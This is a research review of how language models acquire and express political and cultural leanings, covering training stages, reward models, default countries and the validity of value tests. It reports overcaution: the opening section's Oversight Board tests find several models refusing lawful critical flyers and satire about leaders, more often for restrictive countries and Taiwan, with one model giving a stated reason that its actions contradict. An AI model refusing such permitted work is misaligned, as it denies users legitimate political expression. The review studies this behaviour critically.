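A chatbot can also help a government by declining to criticise it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) provides evidence from tests of ten models from six companies, including Meta, using requests in English sent from Australia. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through a trust.

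The requests concerned leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. Asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34% of the time for the first group and 14% for the second. The averages conceal large differences between models:

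| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be the training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a combination of these. The cloud providers' separate content filters are not responsible, because the Board switched them off. The models' own explanations do little to identify the cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes declined to make a flyer about Xi Jinping or Saudi Arabia's crown prince on the grounds that it does not do this for any political leader, yet it made flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles every time.

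State-friendly text is unlikely to be the main cause. The Board asked its questions in English, where the effect that Waight and colleagues describe is weakest. A model that had absorbed a government's view of itself should also praise that government, but when the models gave an opinion in English, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, although it refused 30% of the requests to criticise one.

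The tendency to refuse probably comes from post-training, since a base model mostly just continues the text it receives. The differences between companies, and between two of Google's Gemini models, also point to choices made after pretraining. But post-training alone does not easily explain which leaders the models protected, because it seems unlikely that several companies separately decided to protect the king of Cambodia.

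Training data could explain the selection in a different way. English-language news contains many reports of people going to prison for insulting the Thai king. These reports are often hostile to the law, but a model can still learn from them that criticizing the king is dangerous. If post-training then teaches the model to avoid requests that might put someone at risk, it may refuse to write the flyer even for a user in Brisbane, who can legally hand it out.

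The models' reasons for advising against protest fit this account. When they saw no good reason to protest against a restrictive government, their stated reasoning mentioned risk 57% of the time, compared with 12% for permissive governments. Stated reasoning doesn't reliably show what caused an answer, but a difference this large is at least suggestive. The results for Taiwan also fit, because its laws protect political criticism, yet the models refused requests about it more often than requests about one of the five restrictive places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. A model might well do this if it had learned to avoid sensitive subjects, but not if it were applying local law.

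The models therefore probably learn from their data that some subjects are dangerous, and learn from later training to avoid danger. The Board tested only finished models, so it could not separate these two causes. Researchers could do so by giving the same requests to an open model's checkpoints from different stages of training.

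## What later training changes and what it leaves

Several research teams have compared checkpoints from different stages of training to find out where a model's leanings come from, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets a model's values and that preference optimisation rarely changes them. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, the study of Olmo 3, found large changes at both stages. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced a difference in values to pretraining, and Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model already leaned the same way as the finished assistant.

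The conflict comes partly from the design of the experiments and partly from the mathematics, because SFT and preference optimisation treat the starting model differently.

### How a reward tilts a model

Suppose the worried son asks a model about his mother. With probability 0.6 the model recommends respecting her wishes, and with probability 0.4 it recommends the care home. The developer now trains it to raise a reward model's scores. If training did nothing else, the model might end up producing whatever the reward model happens to overrate, including nonsense. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from where they started. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. As Christian and colleagues explain, the best trade-off between reward and penalty is

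new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / *Z*

where β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to one. If exp(β × reward) is 2 for the reply that respects the mother's wishes and 1 for the other, the products are 1.2 and 0.4. Dividing both by their total, 1.6, gives 0.75 and 0.25.

The result still depends on a reply's starting probability. If the first reply had begun at 0.1, the same reward would have raised it only to 0.18. To raise it to 0.75, the reward would have to multiply its odds by 27. A reply with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Real training only approximates this solution, because it adjusts model parameters that affect every reply at once. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution.

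SFT has no such anchor. It uses the same loss as pretraining, so it pulls the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the example responses. If 90% of the examples about care homes deferred to the parent, enough training would bring the model's probability of deferring to 0.9, whether it started at 0.6 or 0.1. In practice, SFT is short and its examples cover few of the questions that users ask, so the model can keep its earlier leanings on the rest.

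### How fast fine-tuning changes a stance

Bhatia and colleagues measured these effects in four open-weight base models with 3 to 8 billion weights, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. They drew 550 questions from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. They trained one copy of each model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and another on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and responses.

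On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, and the share was already close to its peak after 9% of the training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. These shifts match the training examples related to the test questions, of which 72.3% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. Both datasets were built to teach models to follow instructions, with no political aim. But GPT-3.5, whose answers appear in WildChat, tended to avoid taking sides, and the Llama model learned to do the same while learning to follow instructions.

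Some of the early change may come from the model learning to answer questions rather than from a change in its views. A base model may continue a question instead of answering it, and the LLM judge still has to label the result. Once SFT teaches the model to answer, the labels will shift even if the underlying probabilities have hardly changed. This cannot explain all of the early change, because the two datasets moved the same base model in different directions.

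The finding may extend beyond political stances. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Josh Engels and colleagues, who found that SFT is also responsible for the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

### What preference pairs add

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the SFT models further on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three methods. PPO uses a reward model and penalises movement away from the SFT model. DPO builds the comparison with the SFT model into its loss, and SimPO leaves that comparison out. The researchers conclude that preference optimisation causes "minimal to no" change in values, but their own results for UltraFeedback show more than that. The table gives the change in the shares of supportive, neutral and opposed answers, in percentage points:

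| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5, −5, +1 | +7, −13, +6 | +11, −10, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, −10, 0 | +2, −12, +10 | +18, −17, −1 |
| Climate change | +20, −18, −1 | +1, −10, +10 | +27, −24, −3 |

A rise of 27 points is not minimal, and SimPO's 18 points on immigration exceed the 15 from SFT on Alpaca. All three methods made answers less neutral on every topic, whereas SFT on WildChat had made them more neutral. All three used the same pairs, but on immigration and climate change, DPO mostly turned neutral answers into opposed ones, while the other two methods turned them into supportive ones. It would be fairer to say that preference optimisation changed stances less than SFT on WildChat did, but enough that users could notice.

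The researchers argue convincingly that the changes were not larger because the preferred and rejected responses in both datasets usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs gives the model little push to change its stance. To test this, they had a Qwen model write one supportive and one opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked either all the supportive responses or all the opposed ones as preferred. Support on immigration rose by 53 points when DPO favoured supportive responses. DPO that favoured opposed responses moved the model only part of the way, as the tilting formula predicts when the SFT model rarely gives the preferred answer.

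PPO fits this explanation less well. It raised support on immigration by 11 points with ordinary pairs but left it almost unchanged with these deliberately contrasting ones. Stances moved further under a weaker penalty, so the penalty evidently limited the change, but that does not explain why the clearer pairs had less effect.

### Freedom or love

The tilting formula multiplies the old probability by a factor that depends on the reward. Pretraining affects the old probability and can also affect the reward, because developers usually make a reward model by further training a language model. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each reward model gave to every token in its vocabulary as an answer.

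One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across all ten models, the Llama-based ones ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Even the Llama-based models, though, had more relationship words than achievement words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, by 3.7 to 2.3 on average.

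The researchers found the same difference in the probabilities of the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, before Google and Meta had turned them into assistants. It also appeared in all 21 comparisons between finished Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes and tended to be greater in larger models.

To see how much preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from both families with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. Shrinking it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs from a larger collection, and even then a gap remained between a Qwen-based reward model and the other two. Two reward models from another team still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

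These results concern one-word answers, and a preference for the word "freedom" may have little effect on advice about a care home. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, a common method that saves computing power but may leave more of the original model intact than full training would. Still, the experiment shows that two developers can use the same ratings from the same people and end up rewarding different things.

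### Safety and refusals in Olmo 3

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* followed a wider range of values through Olmo 3's training. It used 43,960 requests, each forcing a trade-off between two of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. An LLM judge scored how far each reply favoured either value. A statistical model then ranked the values from these comparisons, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games.

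The ranking changed most during SFT on ordinary instructions and during DPO. It changed less during an earlier round of SFT on worked reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Values related to safety, such as attention to a user's age or past trauma, rose during SFT, whose data included examples meant to teach safe behaviour. They then fell during DPO. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reports a similar result from tests by Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as a request for dangerous instructions as part of a story.

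The researchers also found a flaw in the test. For many values, a refusal earned the top score, so a model could score highly on intellectual property rights by declining to help. A model that became more cautious in general would therefore score higher on dozens of separate values. Among 12 leading models, the rankings of the Claude models matched the refusal pattern closely, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended strongly in the opposite direction. When the researchers rewrote the requests and the scoring to remove refusals, safety-related values still tended to rise and fall together, though less than before. There is therefore strong evidence that Olmo became less cautious during DPO, but weaker evidence about any single value.

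A model does not always change in the direction that its preference labels favor. Training Olmo on the part of HH-RLHF about avoiding harm made it less safe, even though the preferred responses were safer than the rejected ones, because both were less safe than what Olmo would have written itself. In another test, swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a sample of Olmo's own preference pairs made the model more cautious. This change was larger than the decrease in caution from training on the original labels.

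Such effects may be predictable. In a short paper on the same model, *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the changes during DPO from the dataset alone. They compared Olmo's internal representations of the preferred and rejected responses with its representations of each value. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes.

### Japan and the United States as defaults

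A model's perspective also includes what it assumes when the user leaves something out. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) studied these assumptions in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* They asked eight models 1,320 questions in 24 languages, such as what values shape family life, and told the models to choose the place themselves.

In 43% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, the models chose a country where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, five models chose Japan most often, two chose the United States most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose them equally often. Across the 10,560 questions in English, the models referred to Japan 2,893 times.

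The researchers compared base models with finished ones, in English only, to find when this default grew. They measured how evenly each model spread its choices across countries, with 1 as the maximum. Olmo 3 7B scored 0.74 after pretraining, 0.66 after SFT and 0.64 at the end. The largest Olmo 2 model fell from 0.77 to 0.65 during SFT, then rose to 0.71. Most finished models mentioned more countries than their base versions did, but they also mentioned the United States and Japan more often. The paper reports a less even spread in every finished model, but its figures show a slight rise for one Gemma model, from 0.70 to 0.71.

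Some of this difference may come from how the questions were worded. Base models do not reliably follow an instruction to choose a place, so the researchers reworded each question as a sentence to complete. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, gave base and finished models the same prompts, with three neutral examples, such as sums, to show the format. They asked 44 questions about things that vary by country, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age. In every model family, the finished versions gave the American answer more often than the base versions, even in languages other than English. Across all 32 models in the study, half the answers outside English included the American one, compared with the 26% the researchers would expect if models had no preference for it.

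The increase in American answers after post-training seems to be a side effect of training models to be helpful. Post-trained models list more possible answers, and the extra ones are often American. One model, asked in Korean for the international dialling code, gave Korea's code and then added those of the United States and Japan. The longer lists also made large countries less dominant over smaller ones that share their language.

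Nobody has explained the preference for Japan. The cause may lie in the SFT examples, which Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did not search. The preference does not seem specific to their questions, because *CulTrace* (2025), which examined models' internal processing, also found that one Llama model defaulted to Japanese culture. In the same study, one Gemma model defaulted to the culture of the United States.

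A model may default to one country's norms without matching what people there report. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates of everyday norms with a survey of 90 societies. When the prompt named no country, three of the models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, but those default estimates were not especially close to Americans' survey answers.

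Developers may also find defaults hard to change on purpose. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that a model post-trained for Arabic-speaking culture did not move towards Arab values. The paper attributes much of this result to the test, which consisted of ten survey questions in English, so the training may have had effects that the test missed.

### Who writes and rates the examples

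Since post-training can change this much, it matters who produces the data. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) audited three open datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, and a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4. Five researchers sorted 6,501 items from HH-RLHF into seven kinds of value, then trained a classifier on their labels to sort the rest. Knowledge was the most common value in all three datasets, at 34% to 78%. Justice and rights were the least common, at 0.04% to 1.76%.

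These figures describe what the conversations are about more than what the raters reward. A request for the nearest place to get a flu vaccine counts as "information seeking", and few people ask an assistant about justice. The researchers compared preferred with rejected responses only in HH-RLHF, where the two sets were almost identical, with 1.76% for justice and rights in both. This similarity does not confirm that ordinary preference pairs contain little contrast in values, because the classifier read no more than 128 tokens of each conversation, and the two versions of a conversation in HH-RLHF are the same up to the last reply. It would have given many pairs the same label whatever the replies contained.

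Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, studied the differences within each pair. Their software found recurring ways in which the two responses differ, and a language model described each of these in words. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. Some of the results, in percentage points:

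| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking questions | +7 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
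| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainable options | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Visitors to LMArena, a public website where people vote on anonymous models, strongly dislike refusals, while the raters of HH-RLHF prefer responses that deflect dangerous requests. Developers often mix such datasets, which trains a model on contradictory signals. Even a preference that sounds harmless can affect advice. For example, a model that learned from HH-RLHF might tell the worried son what to do when it would be better to ask what his mother wants.

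The sustainability result shows that preference data can contain a strong contrast in values. Community Alignment asked a model for four responses with "diverse values", so raters could choose between them. In most datasets, the responses come from ordinary sampling and differ mainly in style, tone or willingness to answer. Movva and colleagues warn that features such as sustainability may not have caused the raters' choices. For instance, people may have rejected the sustainable options because they were expensive. The selection of raters may also help explain why some models trained on human feedback gave more left-leaning answers on OpinionQA, a 2023 test that uses American opinion polls.

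Models now do much of the writing and rating of responses. RLHF Book's *From research to practice*, a set of slides on training from human feedback, describes how researchers produced the preference data for the open model Tülu 3. A pool of 22 models wrote the responses, and GPT-4o judged them. A simpler method on the same slides uses no judge. It takes one response from a Qwen model with 3 billion weights and another from a model half that size, and marks the larger model's response as preferred. No person judges the individual responses in either method, and the leanings of the models that wrote them can pass to the model trained on them, as GPT-3.5's neutrality did.

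### What written principles add

Some developers also write down how they want a model to behave. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own replies according to written principles. The rewritten replies become SFT examples. The model then uses the principles to choose the better reply from each of many pairs, and its choices help train a reward model. Anthropic now publishes a constitution for Claude, and OpenAI publishes a Model Spec for its models.

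Outsiders can read a written principle and argue with it, unlike a hundred thousand ratings. A principle can also make ratings more consistent than if each rater followed personal taste. But it changes a model only through the text and scores that people or other models produce from it. Under a principle of respecting autonomy, the model that applies it still has to decide whether this means the son's freedom to arrange his own life or his mother's freedom to stay at home. A language model will tend to decide such questions according to its own training, so the text and scores it produces can reintroduce the leanings of pretraining.

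Principles also conflict with each other. Jifan Zhang and colleagues wrote the trade-offs used in the Olmo 3 study for a 2025 project testing how models behave when their developers' published principles conflict. Later examples can also override a principle, as they overrode the charter in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) works backward from a set of preference pairs to short written principles that would explain the choices, then has an AI annotator apply the principles to see how well they reproduce those choices. A developer could use this method to check whether its raters had followed its published principles.

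### How far the findings agree

The experiments' conclusions conflict more than their results, which can all be true because each team varied something different. Bhatia and colleagues compared different post-training data, deliberately leaving pretraining aside, and found that the data mattered. Christian and colleagues trained different base models on the same preference data and found that the base model mattered. Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining text and found that some of its effect survived post-training.

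The findings on preference optimisation are also compatible with each other if its effect depends on how the paired responses differ from each other and from what the model would have written. Pairs that differ mostly in style should change a model's political stances only modestly. Olmo's pairs evidently differed in how readily the responses complied with requests, and DPO changed how cautious the model was.

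The most plausible account is that pretraining determines which answers a model is likely to give in each of the many roles it can play, and SFT quickly selects one of those roles for the assistant. Preference optimisation then strengthens or weakens answers that the model already gives. Leanings from pretraining should survive best on subjects that the later examples do not cover, or where those examples lean the same way. In Olmo 3, the later examples lean the same way as the base model on politics, so later training probably did little to change that leaning.

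How much each stage contributes is still unknown. Bhatia and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on the same two SFT datasets, so their results could show how different the two families remained afterwards, but the researchers focus on how far and how fast each model changed. Even less is known about reinforcement learning. It hardly changed Olmo 3's values, but a company that also uses this stage to reward replies for pleasing users or following a constitution might see much larger changes.

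## Measuring which opinions and values a model expresses

Every finding about how training changes a model's leanings depends on a test of those leanings. Most tests use survey questions, such as the statements Ceron and colleagues took from voting-advice websites. Others use the model's choices between pairs of outcomes, or text it wrote for another purpose. A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. A value test's score should therefore reveal something about the answers ordinary users get from the model, not merely how it fills in questionnaires.

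### Putting a poll to a model

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for much of the later work. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans about subjects such as guns, privacy and health. Pew also records respondents' age, religion, income and politics, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of the whole public or any of 60 groups.

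A poll gives the share of people who chose each answer. To get comparable shares from a model, Santurkar and colleagues showed it a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next token. They analysed the option of refusing separately and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to one. Companies often do not disclose these probabilities for newer models, so researchers now usually ask the same question many times and count the answers.

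Suppose a question has four options, running from "a great deal" to "not at all". People choose them in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The model has 0.3 too much on the first option and 0.1 too little on each of the others. To turn its distribution into the public's, we have to move 0.1 by one step, 0.1 by two steps and 0.1 by three steps, which adds up to 0.6. This total is the Wasserstein distance, *W*. With *N* options, the largest possible distance is *N* − 1, so the score for one question is

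score = 1 − *W* / (*N* − 1)

Here that is 1 − 0.6/3, or 0.8. The score for a whole survey is the average over its questions, and 1 means a perfect match. The researchers chose this distance because it accounts for the order of the options. If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", but many other measures would treat both answers as equally wrong.

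The same example shows that a model can score well without having an opinion. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 has a distance of only 0.5 from the public and scores 0.83, which is higher than the first model's score. A model that always gives the public's favourite answer scores 0.67. A high score can therefore mean either that a model reflects the public's views or that it spreads its probability across the options.

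This matters for the results. Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, some of them base models and some trained further, mostly with human feedback. On most topics, the models matched the American public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. The table compares two of OpenAI's models with Americans of different politics:

| Group | davinci (base model) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) | Change |
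|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |

The base model was closest to moderates, and the model trained with human feedback was closest to liberals. Across the models, human feedback also shifted the best match towards educated and wealthy people. But the model trained with human feedback was further than the base model from every political group, including liberals. It tended to put nearly all its probability on one answer. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, and no large group of Americans is that uniform. Of the nine models, ada, one of the smallest, matched conservatives and moderates best, quite possibly because it spread its probability more evenly.

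None of the nine models represented Mormons, widowed people or people over 65 well. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group brought its answers only slightly closer to that group's. The models' leanings also varied by topic. For example, text-davinci-003 was generally liberal but gave conservative answers about religion. All nine models are now obsolete. Santurkar and colleagues also warned developers against treating a higher score as a goal, because a model that matched the public perfectly would also reproduce the public's prejudices.

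### A map of the world's values

OpinionQA covers only the United States. To compare countries, researchers often use a map that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed from the World Values Survey, which has asked people about their moral and political beliefs since 1981. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put physical and economic security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, including religion and national pride, to secular ones.

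The map is based on ten survey items. Eight cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, and national pride, and the other two are indices built from several answers. Researchers average each country's answers, put the items on a common scale, and use principal component analysis to find the two weighted sums that capture the most variation between countries. These two sums are each country's coordinates. To place a model on the map, researchers ask it the same questions and apply the same weights to its answers.

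In 2026 *The Economist* plotted 25 models this way in a chart titled "Godless hippies". Most fell in the secular, self-expressive corner, far from most countries' populations and from each other. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was next to the Chinese model Qwen 3.6 Flash at the self-expressive extreme, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was very close to DeepSeek R1, another Chinese model. DeepSeek's R1 and V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis. Grok gave more traditional answers and was apart from the others.

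If these positions are accurate, the country where a model was developed is a poor guide to its values. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* that American values persist in Chinese models. But there are two reasons to doubt that a model's position on the map means the same thing as a country's.

A country's dot is an average over many people, while a model's answers may be nearly identical each time. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* tested 12 models on the same map. Four of them, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, always answered 10 out of 10 when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable. A country would average 10 only if every respondent gave that answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 6.05 on the horizontal axis, more than two units beyond any other model that had a position on the map. A single liberal Swede might also land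 far from Sweden's dot. OpinionQA avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions instead of averages.

The other reason is that every prompt in the same study told the model it was a human being, and many told it to be an "average" or "typical" one. A model that follows this instruction estimates what an average person would say, so its answers are evidence of whom it treats as average. That is a kind of leaning, but it may differ from the one users encounter when they ask for advice.

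### What models write about politicians

Users rarely ask an assistant to rate abortion from 1 to 10, so Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, wanted a test closer to normal use. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically important people, taken from a database based on Wikipedia, using plain prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then read each description and judged what its writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description of Snowden, who leaked American surveillance secrets in 2013, as neutral.

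The researchers repeated this in each of the six official United Nations languages that a model supported. They also gave the political figures 61 tags, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each tag. This avoided assuming in advance that the important division was between left and right.

The clearest contrast was between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. The Chinese models were more favourable to Chinese, Russian, Soviet and North Korean leaders, with some exceptions. The prompting language and the developer's region each affected the results, generally in the same direction, so the contrast was larger when both differed.

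Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures associated with disadvantaged groups and sustainability, while Baidu's model was more favourable to those associated with central planning.

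The study later appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*, and its title overstates what its design can support. Buyl and colleagues compared models by country and by maker, but did not measure the ideology of any company or its staff. The patterns often fit the makers' reputations. However, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled xAI's more than Google's, and few people would group these companies' politics that way. The researchers also did not try to identify causes. For a Chinese developer's models, different training text, different raters or government rules could each produce the same result.

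Each model also judged its own writing, which makes the results harder to interpret. A model that treats praise of human rights activists as plain fact may rate an admiring description of one as neutral. Using the same judge for all 19 models, and having people check its labels, would have shown whether the descriptions differed or only the ratings. Model size may also have affected the results, since the two models from Arab countries, which stood out most from the rest, were much smaller than most of the American ones.

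The regional differences are compatible with the finding that American values persist in Chinese models. Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average score for each tag, so their regional comparisons show which models are relatively favourable to something. A Chinese model can rate Communist leaders more favourably than an American model does and still give survey answers closer to those of Americans than to those of people in China. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that the differences may be relatively small in isolation, and that he is concerned about the scale on which people use these models.

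### Losing a text's values in the retelling

A model's leanings can also show in how it restates other people's opinions. In 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that had little training in following instructions (*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, 2026). They asked it to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures, and compared the values in each summary with those in the original.

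Some summaries reversed the values of the original text. They presented Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, turned Angela Merkel's humanitarian appeal into an argument for controlling immigration, and turned a feminist passage by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice that assumed men and women are different by nature. Summaries of United Nations and UNESCO documents preserved the original values better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that language written to win agreement from many governments is harder to distort.

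More than 93% of GPT-3's training data was in English, and its summary on the subject of guns resembles a common American view. But this was an exploratory study of selected examples, and GPT-3, as a base model, was bad at summarising. Given a few lines of de Beauvoir about women and men, it might continue with dating advice because dating advice is common on the web. That is still an effect of the training data, but it is a failure to stay on the subject more than a preference for one side of it. GPT-3 may have summarised UN documents more faithfully because their formal style rarely leads into any other kind of text. Testing matched American and foreign texts, with many summaries of each, would separate these explanations.

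### When the format changes the answer

If a test measures a property of the model, small changes to the test should not change the results much. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examined three assumptions behind tests of cultural values: that a model's answers are stable, that its answers on some issues predict its answers on others, and that instructions can reliably make it answer like people from a given culture. The study used leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral.

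One study tested stability with 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. It reversed the order of the options, so that a list might begin with "not at all important" instead of "very important", and varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the words of the option. Neither change affects the meaning of the question, but all five models changed their answers significantly. The effect of the format was often greater than the standard deviation of countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change in format could therefore shift a model's answers by more than a country typically differs from the average.

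Less direct questions had the same problem. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 600 job applicants' cover letters in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and then asked the models which version they preferred. The models' preferences depended on whether they compared the two versions or rated each separately.

The second assumption was no better supported. Predictions of a model's overall cultural position from a few cultural dimensions were close to random and depended heavily on which dimensions the researchers included. Different dimensions are only partly correlated in human populations too, so this result is less damning than it sounds. The third assumption also lacked support, because even prompts that the researchers had optimised to make a model answer like people from a particular culture produced erratic answers that did not resemble theirs.

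Despite the paper's title, the instability in the survey test was systematic, with answers changing according to the order and the reply format. Khan and colleagues largely ruled out chance by using a temperature of 0, and repeated each query three times. Test designers can remove much of an order effect by presenting every question in both orders and averaging the results. The finding weakens published results that rest on a single format.

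A test can also make a model appear to have a preference by leaving out an option. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and ten in Nigeria, and concluded that large models have coherent values, including preferences for some countries' people over others'. Khan and colleagues report that the main findings did not hold up when the model could also answer that it was indifferent. Without that option, the test hides indifference, and under greedy decoding even a split of 0.51 to 0.49 between two countries looks like a firm preference.

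Forced choices remain popular. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* uses thousands of them to rank people, companies and countries by how much Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and other recent models favour them. It presents the results as the models' own preferences.

### Noise in the map

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* applies a similar check to the World Values Survey map. The study put the ten items to each model in 30 prompts, ten each in a neutral, friendly and combative tone. It also repeated one prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random draws.

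For each model and question, the study calculated a noise-to-signal ratio by adding the standard deviation across seeds to the standard deviation across prompts, then dividing by the standard deviation between models. A ratio above 1 means that a single model's answers vary more than the models differ from each other. Excluding three cases of consistent refusal, the ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question (42%). On average, it was highest for abortion and lowest for the autonomy index.

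Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved another model by only 0.11 units. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone made models' answers more secular and more self-expressive, so results from the neutral prompt did not overstate either tendency.

The "signal" in the ratio behind the 42% is the difference between models, so the ratio shows whether the test can tell two models apart, not whether the models as a group differ from most people. If all 12 models gave nearly the same liberal answer, the signal would be close to zero and small variations would be enough to fail the test, even though the shared leaning would be obvious.

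Some of the instability is minor. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer about homosexuality differed from its first one in 25 of 29 other prompts, but its answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes were probably a point or two. However, the study understates random variation for some models. It recorded none for Claude because the researchers ran it at fixed settings.

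Rewording a question to avoid one problem can cause another. The researchers first asked about "the role of God" because an Arabic-language model would not answer the survey's original wording. That version had a median ratio of 1.45, the worst of the ten. When they went back to asking how important God is, the median fell to 0.95. Refusals also leave gaps where cultures differ most. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer about homosexuality and abortion in all 30 prompts, so the researchers could not place it on the map. Counting refusals as answers would be worse because, as the Olmo 3 tests showed, caution can then look like a set of values.

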